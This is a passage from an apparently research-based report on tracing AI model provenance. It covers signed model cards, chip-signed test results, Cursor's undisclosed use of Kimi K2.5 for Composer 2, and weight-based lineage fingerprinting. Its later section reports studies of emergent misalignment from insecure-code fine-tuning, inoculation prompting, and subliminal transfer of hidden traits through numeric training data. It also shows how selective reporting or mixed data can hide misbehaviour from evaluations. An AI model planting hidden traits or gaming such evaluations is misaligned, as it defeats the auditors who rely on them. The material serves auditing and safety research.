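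These are the judgements of two practitioners, and the memo contains no survey of suppliers. But Friedman led the US government's work on bills of materials for ordinary software. The two practitioners also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep bills for AI internally, possibly because it expects the government to require them. That would suggest demand matters more than secrecy for at least some suppliers.

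Friedman and Leiserson's model legislation lists 21 fields for officials to consider, and intended use is not one of them. They argue that people first need a common vocabulary for uses. This is reasonable if software has to compare the entries, since one supplier may write "billing enquiries" and another "customer support". But a person trying to hold an author to a stated purpose can read either phrase, so free text would be enough.

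The 21 fields do include references to supporting documents such as model cards, so the bill could still link to a statement of purpose. The signature on the bill would then cover the card's web address but not its text, which the publisher could rewrite at any time. Adding a hash of the card to the bill would solve this.

### Model Spec and constitution

The fullest statements of intent are much longer than a model card. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has issued dated revisions since. The spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority when a developer and a user disagree. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which runs to dozens of pages and explains the reasons for much of its guidance. Unusually for a statement of intent, it credits individual authors, with Amanda Askell as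 the main one, though the credit is for writing the text and not for creating the model's weights.

Unlike the card for the billing adapter in the first section, Anthropic's constitution affects training. The company uses it at several stages, and Claude uses it to produce training examples. A provenance record like those of Atlas could therefore list the document's hash among the inputs. This would prove that the text went into the process, but not that the model learned to follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

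The company could tie a version of such a document to a model by signing a statement that contains the hashes of both. This would show which version applies if the company releases a model in March and revises the document in June. Without a signed link, observers can compare the dates, but the company may have trained the model on an earlier draft.

Checking the link is easy only for open models. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss, so anyone could hash them and compare the result with a published hash. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run on machines that customers can't inspect. For those, a published hash would stop the company from later claiming it meant different weights, but a customer would not know whether those weights had produced a particular answer.

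### A signed card for the billing adapter

If the company signs the billing adapter's model card along with its weights, the card might contain these entries (with shortened hashes):

| Field | Entry | What a stranger can check |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Hash 3f9a | Whether the file matches |
| Base model | Hash 61d2 | Whether they have the same base |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | What the terms allow |
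| Training data | 50,000 support conversations, hash c07e | Nothing, unless the company shares the file |
| Test score | Admitted ignorance on 90 of 100 unanswerable questions, hash 88b1 | The score, if the questions are public |
| Purpose | Support for billing enquiries | That the company declared it |
| Out of scope | Advice on debt | That the company declared it |

The base model's hash identifies the model that the test score applies to, but it doesn't prove that the company trained the adapter on that model.

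The licence entry shows the terms the company offered, but the company may not have had the right to offer them. The base model's licence may restrict what people do with adapters, and customers may have rights over their old conversations. More than one licence can also apply to the same model. DeepSeek's distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) have an MIT licence but are also subject to the terms of the models they started from, according to Chae and colleagues.

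The hash of the training data is useless to the public at first. It becomes useful when an auditor or a court obtains a file from the company and needs to check whether it is the one listed on the card. Somebody still has to read the data to verify the company's description of it as "support conversations".

A stranger can check the test score more thoroughly than any other entry, provided the company publishes the questions and its rule for deciding what counts as admitting ignorance. A rerun with the same questions and settings should give nearly the same score, though some difference is normal with new questions. An adapter that admits ignorance 90% of the time would score 85 or less on about one in fourteen sets of 100 questions. A score of 60 would be far too low to attribute to chance, but could occur if the new questions were of a different kind.

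Nobody can rerun a purpose, so the last two entries remain the company's word.

### Test results signed by a chip

The company might want to keep its test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, or keep the adapter secret and sell access to it. In either case, outsiders can't rerun the test. Hugging Face offers a workaround in which the developer sends the model to a trusted certifier, which runs the test and signs the result. The developer still has to disclose the model to the certifier, and the certifier can report only what it knows how to measure.

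Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use a trusted execution environment instead. The developer loads a test program into the protected hardware, which computes a hash of it. The program reads the model and the test questions, hashes both and runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement, which for the billing adapter might be

Sign("admits ignorance", h(model), h(questions), 90/100)

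A verifier who trusts the chip's maker (Intel, in the prototype) and knows what the program does can accept that running it on this model and these questions gave this result, even if they distrust the company and everything else on its computer.

A developer could also use the method to prove the proportion of women in a confidential training dataset, or that a model was trained with a particular technique for protecting privacy. Duddu and colleagues chose hardware partly for its speed. A zero-knowledge system they cite takes 72 seconds for one pass through about 262,000 records with logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model than a neural network.

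A genuine result can still mislead, because the developer chooses which test to run and which results to publish. Suppose the adapter admits ignorance only 85% of the time. On a random set of 100 questions, it has about a 10% chance of scoring 90 or more. If the company tries ten sets, it has about a 65% chance of getting such a score at least once, and it can then publish that result with a valid signature from the chip. The customer could prevent this by choosing the questions, or the company could put the hash of one set in a public log and promise to report that result, whatever it is. The company may also have trained the adapter on the test questions, which a signature on the test alone would not reveal.

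For claims that don't result from a calculation, Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from trusted outsiders, who might, for example, vouch for where a dataset came from. The patients' consent in the clinic example would need such a certificate. An outsider could in principle also certify a purpose after interviewing the developers and reading their plans, but would only be certifying that the plans exist.

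Later systems apply similar methods to bills of materials. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill during training, with hashes and details of the datasets, the model and the computing environment. The information therefore doesn't have to be extracted from a web page afterwards.

Duddu and colleagues also propose "inference cards", in which the hardware signs a statement that a particular model gave a particular answer to an input. These could help a customer of a closed model who has a signed statement linking the model's weights to a behaviour document. The card would show that an answer came from those weights, and the customer could compare the answer with the document.

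### When the signer turns out to be wrong

A signed purpose is testimony. A known party declared, on a date that a public log can confirm, what a component was for.

Suppose the billing adapter gives a customer the wrong due date and she has to pay a late fee. The company can't say afterwards that the adapter was only a demonstration, because the model card lists billing enquiries as its intended use. If she had instead asked the adapter for debt advice, the company could point out that it had ruled out that use before she complained. In both cases the card settles what the company had said about the adapter, which is often the first thing people argue about. Whether the company owes her anything is a separate legal question.

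The wrong answer doesn't prove that the declared purpose was false, because the company may sincerely have meant the adapter to answer billing questions and done a bad job, and a model can behave in ways that nobody intended. To show that the purpose was a lie, an investigator would need other evidence of what the company wanted, such as internal messages, or training conversations that were mostly sales pitches. The hash of the training data helps here because if the company hands over a cleaner file, the file won't match the hash.

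A false test score is easier to expose. The Coalition for Secure AI relies on loss of trust in the signer as the penalty. This works fairly well against a company that wants to keep selling models, but hardly works against someone who signed with a new email account and can easily open another. A signature from an employee's account raises a different problem, because the employee may have left the company by the time anyone complains.

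An honest signer can also be wrong. If the company discovers that the adapter misreads bills in foreign currencies, it can sign a new card that adds the limitation. The old card will still verify, because its hash and signature haven't changed, and a careless distributor could keep supplying it. Users therefore need to be able to find the newest card for a set of weights, as well as check that a card is genuine. The old card is still useful as evidence of what the company claimed when a particular customer relied on it.

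## An undeclared parent model: Cursor's Composer 2 and lineage read from the weights

A signed card is evidence of what a company said about a model, but it cannot reveal what the company left out. In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on.

### What Cursor left out

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credits the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run", which prepared it for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). Continued pretraining starts from a model that has already been pretrained, so a specialist could have guessed that Composer 2 had a parent. Cursor didn't name the parent or its developer in the post.

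VentureBeat reported that within hours, a developer known as Fynn inspected the editor's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI and has a trillion weights. The identifier is only an unsigned label, but a company has no obvious reason to name its own model after another company's.

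Cursor soon confirmed the connection. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president: "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" He added that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. That figure is Cursor's own, and it doesn't mean a quarter of the weights are Moonshot's, because later training can change all of them. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Rush then named Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's website, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, and thanked the team behind it. The report itself, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), describes the same two phases of training.

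On its Kimi account, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Both companies therefore agree about the parent, and Cursor admits that it should have disclosed the parent. Accounts differ on who discovered it. VentureBeat and Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* credit Fynn, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) credits Kimi employees. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* claims that Moonshot staff found that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's and publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the licence and paid. Fynn and the Moonshot staff may both have discovered it.

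It is also unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence permits commercial use. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an extra attribution duty applies above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. BestHub reports that a product above that threshold must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor appears to exceed it, since Financial Express puts its annual revenue at more than $2 billion, or about $167 million a month. BestHub reaches the same conclusion from Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation, which is weaker evidence because a valuation doesn't measure revenue. If the public licence applied, Cursor should have displayed the name. But Cursor had access through a commercial partnership, and Moonshot didn't say in its statement whether the partnership had its own attribution terms.

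Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, on the same Kimi checkpoint. By November the parent model mattered for reasons unrelated to the licence. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report by two US House committees. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, had told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

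### What a shared tokenizer proves

If Moonshot's staff did rely on the tokenizer, they reached the right conclusion from weak evidence, because anyone can train a new model with a published tokenizer. Cisco gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which use the same tokenizer but have no weights in common.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested a similar clue that is available from outside. Many services report how many tokens they counted in each request. Tokens are the units into which a tokenizer cuts text. Suppose the reported counts for three texts are 12, 30 and 55 with one model and 20, 38 and 63 with another. The constant difference of 8 suggests that both use the same tokenizer and that the second adds eight tokens of hidden instructions. Chen scored each pair of models on 30 texts, by the share that had the most common difference in token count.

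On 12 pairs of models, Chen found a threshold that perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones. Only six of 12 new pairs gave usable data, and on those the threshold correctly identified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related ones. The result shows how easily a method can look perfect on the pairs used to tune it, though some of the "related" pairs may not have had a common ancestor, because Chen counted models as related if they had the same family name.

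### Why related weights look alike

The weights are much better evidence. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, and the units in a layer can do the same jobs in any order, so two teams that train the same design separately end up with very different numbers in the same positions. Fine-tuning starts with the parent's numbers and usually changes them only a little.

The cosine is one way to measure the resemblance between two models' lists of weights. It equals the sum of the products of the weights at matching positions, divided by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). A cosine of 1 means that the lists are proportional, and a cosine near 0 means that they are unrelated.

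| Model | Weights | Cosine with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 3, −1, 2, −2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned child | 3, −1, 2, −1 | 0.97 |
| Independent model | 1, 2, −2, −1 | −0.07 |

Two independent models could easily have a high cosine by chance if only four weights were compared. Over a million independent random weights, the cosine would typically be about 0.001, so even 0.1 would need an explanation.

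Lineage tests therefore can't use a hash and need a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the weights change slightly.

### Cisco's screen and five signals

Cisco released its open-source Model Provenance Kit in April 2026. The kit compares two models or searches for a model's relatives in a database of about 150 base models.

It begins with an architecture screen, which reads each model's configuration file for details such as the number and size of its layers. According to the documentation, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, if the designs match exactly, or belong to the same family and have matching dimensions, the kit reports a "confirmed match" and the weights play no part in the decision. Otherwise it calculates five signals from the weights:

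| Signal | What the kit compares | Why it should survive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchors | How close selected tokens are to one another inside the model | The tokens move slightly but keep their arrangement |
| Embedding lengths | The distribution of the sizes of the tokens' number lists | It reflects word frequencies in the original training |
| Normalisation layers | Small sets of weights that rescale values between layers | They remain stable |
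| Layer energy | The overall size of each layer's weights, from first to last | Small changes barely affect a layer's total |
| Weight values | Weights in corresponding layers | Small changes leave the cosine near 1 |

The kit takes a weighted average of these signals and skips any it can't calculate, for example when the models have different numbers of layers. The tokenizer doesn't count towards the result.

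According to Cisco's announcement, the kit computes the fifth signal by comparing weight values directly, as in the cosine example, but according to the documentation, it compares a statistical summary of each layer. A summary would probably be less distinctive, because unrelated layers can have similar averages and spreads.

The architecture screen is harder to defend. In the kit's definitions, Cisco counts two models as related only if a chain of derivation connects their weights, and explicitly excludes shared architecture as a basis. Yet a team that copied a published configuration file and trained a model from scratch could get a confirmed match. Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from Open LLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture, presumably because their configuration files differ in some detail.

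### Four errors in 111 pairs

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, including difficult ones such as merged adapters and unrelated models with the same tokenizer. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4%. Of the pairs the kit classified as related, 98.1% were (its precision), and it found 94.6% of the related pairs (its recall). These percentages imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

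Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or completely rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes would explain a missed relative but don't seem to explain the false match. One false match in 56 is also too few to give a precise error rate. The true rate for pairs like these could plausibly be as high as 9%, which matters to anyone who wants to accuse a company of hiding a parent model.

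The accuracy figure is probably optimistic too, because Cisco used the same 111 pairs to choose the weight of each signal. Chen's perfect score fell on new pairs, and Cisco reports no such test on pairs it had set aside.

A later study, *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), partially checks the kit's weight signals on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen and others on Meta's Llama or its own models. Using only those signals, the study found each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 184 models. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the neighbours of the Qwen-based group, compared with 12% of the catalogue and none of the neighbours of the Llama-based group. The signals therefore follow the documented ancestry on average, but an average over 22 models is a much weaker result than correctly identifying the ancestry of any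 one of them.

Chang and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour, using a method from the company VAIL. By this measure, the Nemotron models that NVIDIA had built on its own base had more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance (20.4% against 14.9%). This may be because NVIDIA trained some of its models on text generated by Qwen. Such training can make models behave alike even if neither inherited the other's weights, and Cisco's definitions don't count it as descent.

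### Testing a model by asking it questions

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers. The tester gives a suspect model and its possible parent the same short, random prompts and compares the first token each produces. The prompts avoid predictable continuations, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be".

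The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the suspect and its possible parent agree. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models. These should be good at the same things as the possible parent but not be ancestors of the suspect. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if μ is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control.

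Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. The gap is about 6.3 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 50 prompts and nearly the same proportions (31 and 24), the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. The tester also has to correct for multiple comparisons. With ten controls, the strongest result must have less than a 0.5% probability of arising by chance, and the threshold rises step by step to 5% for the weakest.

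In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the method had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. So on a similar mix of models, roughly one accusation in 10 to 20 would be false. The statistical correction doesn't prevent this, because it limits only errors due to chance. For example, two medical models from different companies may agree because they were trained on similar material. If all the controls are general-purpose models, that agreement will look like descent.

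*One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that customers reach through resellers, comparing how often 165 models give each possible one-token answer to the same question. The method assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. When checking whether an endpoint was serving a particular model, it had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it wrongly rejected genuine models as often as it wrongly accepted others. The paper also reports that one company's flagship model, sold under the company's own brand, gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

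### Could these tools have settled the Composer 2 case?

Cisco cites Composer 2 as an example of why provenance matters, but outsiders couldn't have used Cisco's kit on it, because the kit needs the model's weights. Cursor sells the model by the token inside its own editor, and neither of its two announcements offers the weights. Cursor would have had to run the kit itself or give an auditor a copy of the weights. An auditor would then have had a good chance of finding the parent, since Moonshot is among the publishers in the kit's database. If Cursor had kept Kimi's configuration unchanged, the architecture screen alone would have reported a match.

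A query test would also have been difficult. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, found no way to call the first Composer model directly and had to use the chat panel in Cursor's editor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists only that editor as a way to use Composer 2.5. An editor normally adds its own instructions to the user's prompt, which could change the first token of the answer. Nikolić and colleagues also tested models with at most 4 billion weights, about 1/250 the size of Kimi K2.5. They warn that heavy further training can hide a parent, and Robinson estimates that Cursor did three quarters of the computing. A failure to match Kimi would therefore have been very weak evidence against it as the parent, though a match would have been suggestive.

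A leaked label followed by an admission settled the case. The admission meets Cisco's standard of evidence because Rush's post is official documentation that names the parent and the method. Cisco also accepts a direct comparison of the two models' files or an authoritative outside analysis. Chang and colleagues say a high similarity score isn't enough by itself, and Cisco's rule in doubtful cases is to treat the models as independent.

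Signatures wouldn't have exposed the omission, because Cursor could have validly signed Composer 2's files without mentioning Kimi. A bill of materials can list a parent model, but Cursor would have filled it in. A fingerprint doesn't depend on the maker's honesty or cooperation if someone else can get the weights or enough of the model's answers.

Fingerprinting is less certain than checking a signature, because a lineage test gives a score with a known risk of error rather than a yes or no. A maker who wants to hide a parent can also alter the model to weaken the resemblance. Nikolić and colleagues exclude such makers from their tests, so their error rates apply only to makers who aren't trying to evade detection.

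Even a correct match shows only that two models are related. Similarity is the same in both directions, so an investigator needs release dates or documents to tell the parent from the child. The score doesn't identify anyone at Moonshot or Cursor, or show what either company wanted its model to do. It also can't settle the licence dispute, because the weights would be the same whether or not Cursor had permission to use Kimi.

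## Fine-tuning that taught more than its authors intended

If Cursor had named Kimi K2.5 from the start and signed a truthful account of its data, code and settings, customers would have known where Composer 2 came from, but they could still have been wrong about what it had learned. In two experiments published in 2025, the researchers knew everything that went into a fine-tuning run, and the model still picked up behaviour that those inputs gave little reason to expect.

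### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In the first experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant answers with code that has a security hole. The user hasn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant doesn't mention the problem. When the researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions or offered dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

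A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-meaning it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the model gave misaligned answers, because the researchers had picked the eight questions for producing interesting behaviour.

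A provenance record of this run could have listed the base model, the dataset's hash, the training code and every setting. Someone who read all 6,000 examples would have expected the model to write insecure code, but would have had no reason to expect it to praise Nazis.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it much less common in other models. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment also fell in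 GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5-397B.

Smaller models can also become misaligned, because other data can have a stronger effect than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results for Qwen3-32B in which insecure code produced no misalignment and medical data produced a misalignment rate of about 42%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. The effect holds on fairly recent large open models, but the closed models in these tests are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the results may not carry over to newer closed models.

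The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before showing any measurable misalignment. If one company released the step-8 copy and another the step-40 copy, their provenance records could be identical except for the step count and the hash of the weights. A reader who knew this research would check the step count, but would still need a behavioural test to find the safe limit. For Qwen3-235B, that limit was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with the other.

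### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Vulnerable code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | Little or none |
| Educational | Vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same vulnerable code | Little or none |

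The insecure and educational datasets contain identical assistant answers and differ only in the user's request. Fine-tuning of this kind usually trains the model only on the answers, so both runs trained it to produce the same code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that the educational models wrote insecure code about as often as the insecure models, so they did learn the task. Betley and colleagues' explanation is that an assistant can have an innocent reason to write vulnerable code for a teacher, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user suggests malice.

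Unlike the purpose on the billing adapter's model card, the purpose in the educational dataset was part of the training text. It changed what the model learned, even though the user who stated it was imaginary and there was presumably no class. The researchers had the same intention for both datasets, which was to see how the model would generalise, so a signed statement of that intention would not have distinguished the model that became misaligned from the one that didn't.

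A record can also omit this purpose. The two datasets have different hashes, but a hash doesn't show which one contains the explanation, and a description such as "6,000 coding tasks answered with vulnerable code" fits both.

Dubiński and colleagues later trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the educational data and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped each question in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The same test gave only 0.3% in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have confined some of the bad behaviour to conversations that resemble the training data instead of preventing it.

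Nadaf couldn't reproduce the control in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and those trained on the educational version 4.5–8.0%, so if anything the order was reversed. This is a weak test, because insecure code has little reliable effect on models of that size. Nadaf also calculated how far the first training step would shift the model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of unrelated prompts. The shift was larger for the insecure data than for the educational data in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift the two had in common, and ordinary chat data produced a larger shift than either. The purpose stated in the data had a slight but detectable effect on this small model.

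### Asking for the bad behaviour on purpose

Tan and colleagues turned the effect into a technique called inoculation prompting. Before training, they add a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to request the unwanted behaviour, and they leave the prompt out after training.

The simplest demonstration used maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added to the training examples, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals, although none of the training answers were in English.

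The likely reason is that training changes a model less when the model already does what the examples show. With the usual training objective, the push towards an answer is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gives it. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction cuts the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the model more likely to write in capitals, so the push towards capitals stays strong.

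Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to inoculate models against emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, GPT-4.1-mini's share of misaligned answers fell from about 20% to about 3%. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code. The prompt also worked on models trained to cheat at tasks. Training on data that expressed only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also made models misaligned, and the prompt helped there too. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention any flaw in the code gave no protection.

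An auditor who searched the inoculated dataset for alarming text would find "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example, but nothing like it in the original dataset. Judging by the text alone, the auditor would probably reject the model trained on the inoculated dataset, even though it behaves better.

The protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models became misaligned again under harmless instructions, such as one to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another test, they trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 innocuous-looking answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as the favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same answer format as the training data. Most inoculated models almost never did so, but the rate rose to nearly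 100% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts revive the behaviour most strongly when the model's internal representation of them is similar to that of the training prompt, and this similarity predicts their effect better than similar wording does. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports cases in toy experiments where the method overshot or backfired.

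Mixing in good data can hide a problem in the same way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. An evaluator could truthfully sign the first result even though a customer using the model for programming would be working in conditions closer to the second test.

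### A fondness for cats, passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues ran the other experiment and named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats and has it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before this training.

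The size of the increase varies widely. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with owls, GPT-4.1 named owls about 10% of the time before training and 25% after training on some 30,000 examples. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used a million number sequences, a Qwen2.5-7B student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings.

Someone reading the numbers would see nothing about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research that attributes the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different digits. Excluding those positions from training removes most of the effect.

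Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer largely requires the teacher and the student to have the same base model. A toy model with one adjustable weight, w, shows why this could matter. Its score for a certain number is 2w and its score for owls is 3w. The weight starts at 1, so the scores are 2 and 3. To raise the owl score, someone makes a teacher by increasing w to 1.5 in a copy of the model. The teacher's owl score rises to 4.5, but its number score also rises to 3. A student with the same base, trained only to match the teacher's number score, also ends up with w = 1.5 and therefore an owl score of 4.5.

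A different base might calculate its number score as 2w and its owl score as 6 − 3w. It starts with the same two scores, 2 and 3, but when it learns the number score of 3, its owl score falls to 1.5. In the cat experiment, the teacher's weights don't change, but the instruction acts much like a fixed addition to the model's internal values, and the student learns a similar addition.

A shared base also mattered in most later tests. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes training Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo model, and OLMo students on numbers from a Qwen model, to test preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. The largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a test of a skill instead of a preference, using a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The teacher learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered unrelated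 instructions. When a student with the same base trained on those answers, its letter counting improved by 16.8 percentage points. A control student trained on the unmodified model's answers stayed at about the original level, 26.6%. A student built on a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its own control.

A shared base seems to make the transfer much stronger, but transfer can still occur between models with different bases. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training on Qwen's numbers, and in a few percent of its answers afterward. The same paper cites work in which ordinary prose, unlike numbers, carried a trait between model families. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models without chat training that had different starting weights, training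 data, sizes or architectures.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on adapters. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports that the effect doesn't require low-rank adapters. Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains its models. Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13% when there was no system prompt.

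### Recording who wrote the training data

Suppose the company with the billing adapter had trained it on 50,000 support conversations generated by another model. The signed card could give the dataset's hash and an accurate description, and an auditor could read every conversation and find nothing wrong. If that model had an unwanted trait and was built on the same base model as the adapter, the adapter might still acquire the trait.

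Here the record needs to identify the model that wrote the data, ideally by a hash of its weights, and include the system prompt that model received. In the cat experiment, the teacher differs from an ordinary copy of the same model only in its system prompt, so "generated by Qwen2.5-7B" would be true of both the affected dataset and a harmless one. A tool like Atlas could capture the model's identity and the prompt if the company generated the data inside the recorded pipeline, but not if it bought a finished file.

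With those entries, a customer could at least see that the adapter shared a base with the model that wrote its training data, and ask for more tests. Cisco's definition of lineage would leave this link out because it doesn't count training on another model's output as descent. To find out whether a trait had passed through the data, the company could copy the control in *Beyond Owls* and train a second adapter on an unmodified model's answers to the same prompts. Any consistent difference between the two adapters would come from which model wrote the answers. This requires another training run, which takes fairly little compute for an adapter.

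### A trait in one small adapter

Users can switch an adapter off, so they can easily check whether it is causing a model's bad answers. Edward Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, can induce emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice. On a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 numbers and can only add more or less of one fixed pattern, which researchers call a direction, to the layer's output.

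Subliminal preferences can be similarly concentrated. Nief and colleagues found that in adapters with ranks below 64, the strongest single direction reproduced most of the effect. They also switched adapters on for only some words of a conversation. For cats and eagles, the two preferences they tested this way, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the preference, and switching it on everywhere else removed it.

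Nadaf tried to find where misalignment comes from before any bad training takes place. The method takes the same text and has the unmodified model read it twice, once with an instruction that the speaker is reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker is cautious. The difference in the model's internal values gives a small set of directions, and Nadaf then removed or added them:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
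|---|---|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same training with the directions removed from the model's internal values throughout | 0.0% |
| The same training with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No training, with the directions added at increasing strength | From 0% up to 45.4% |

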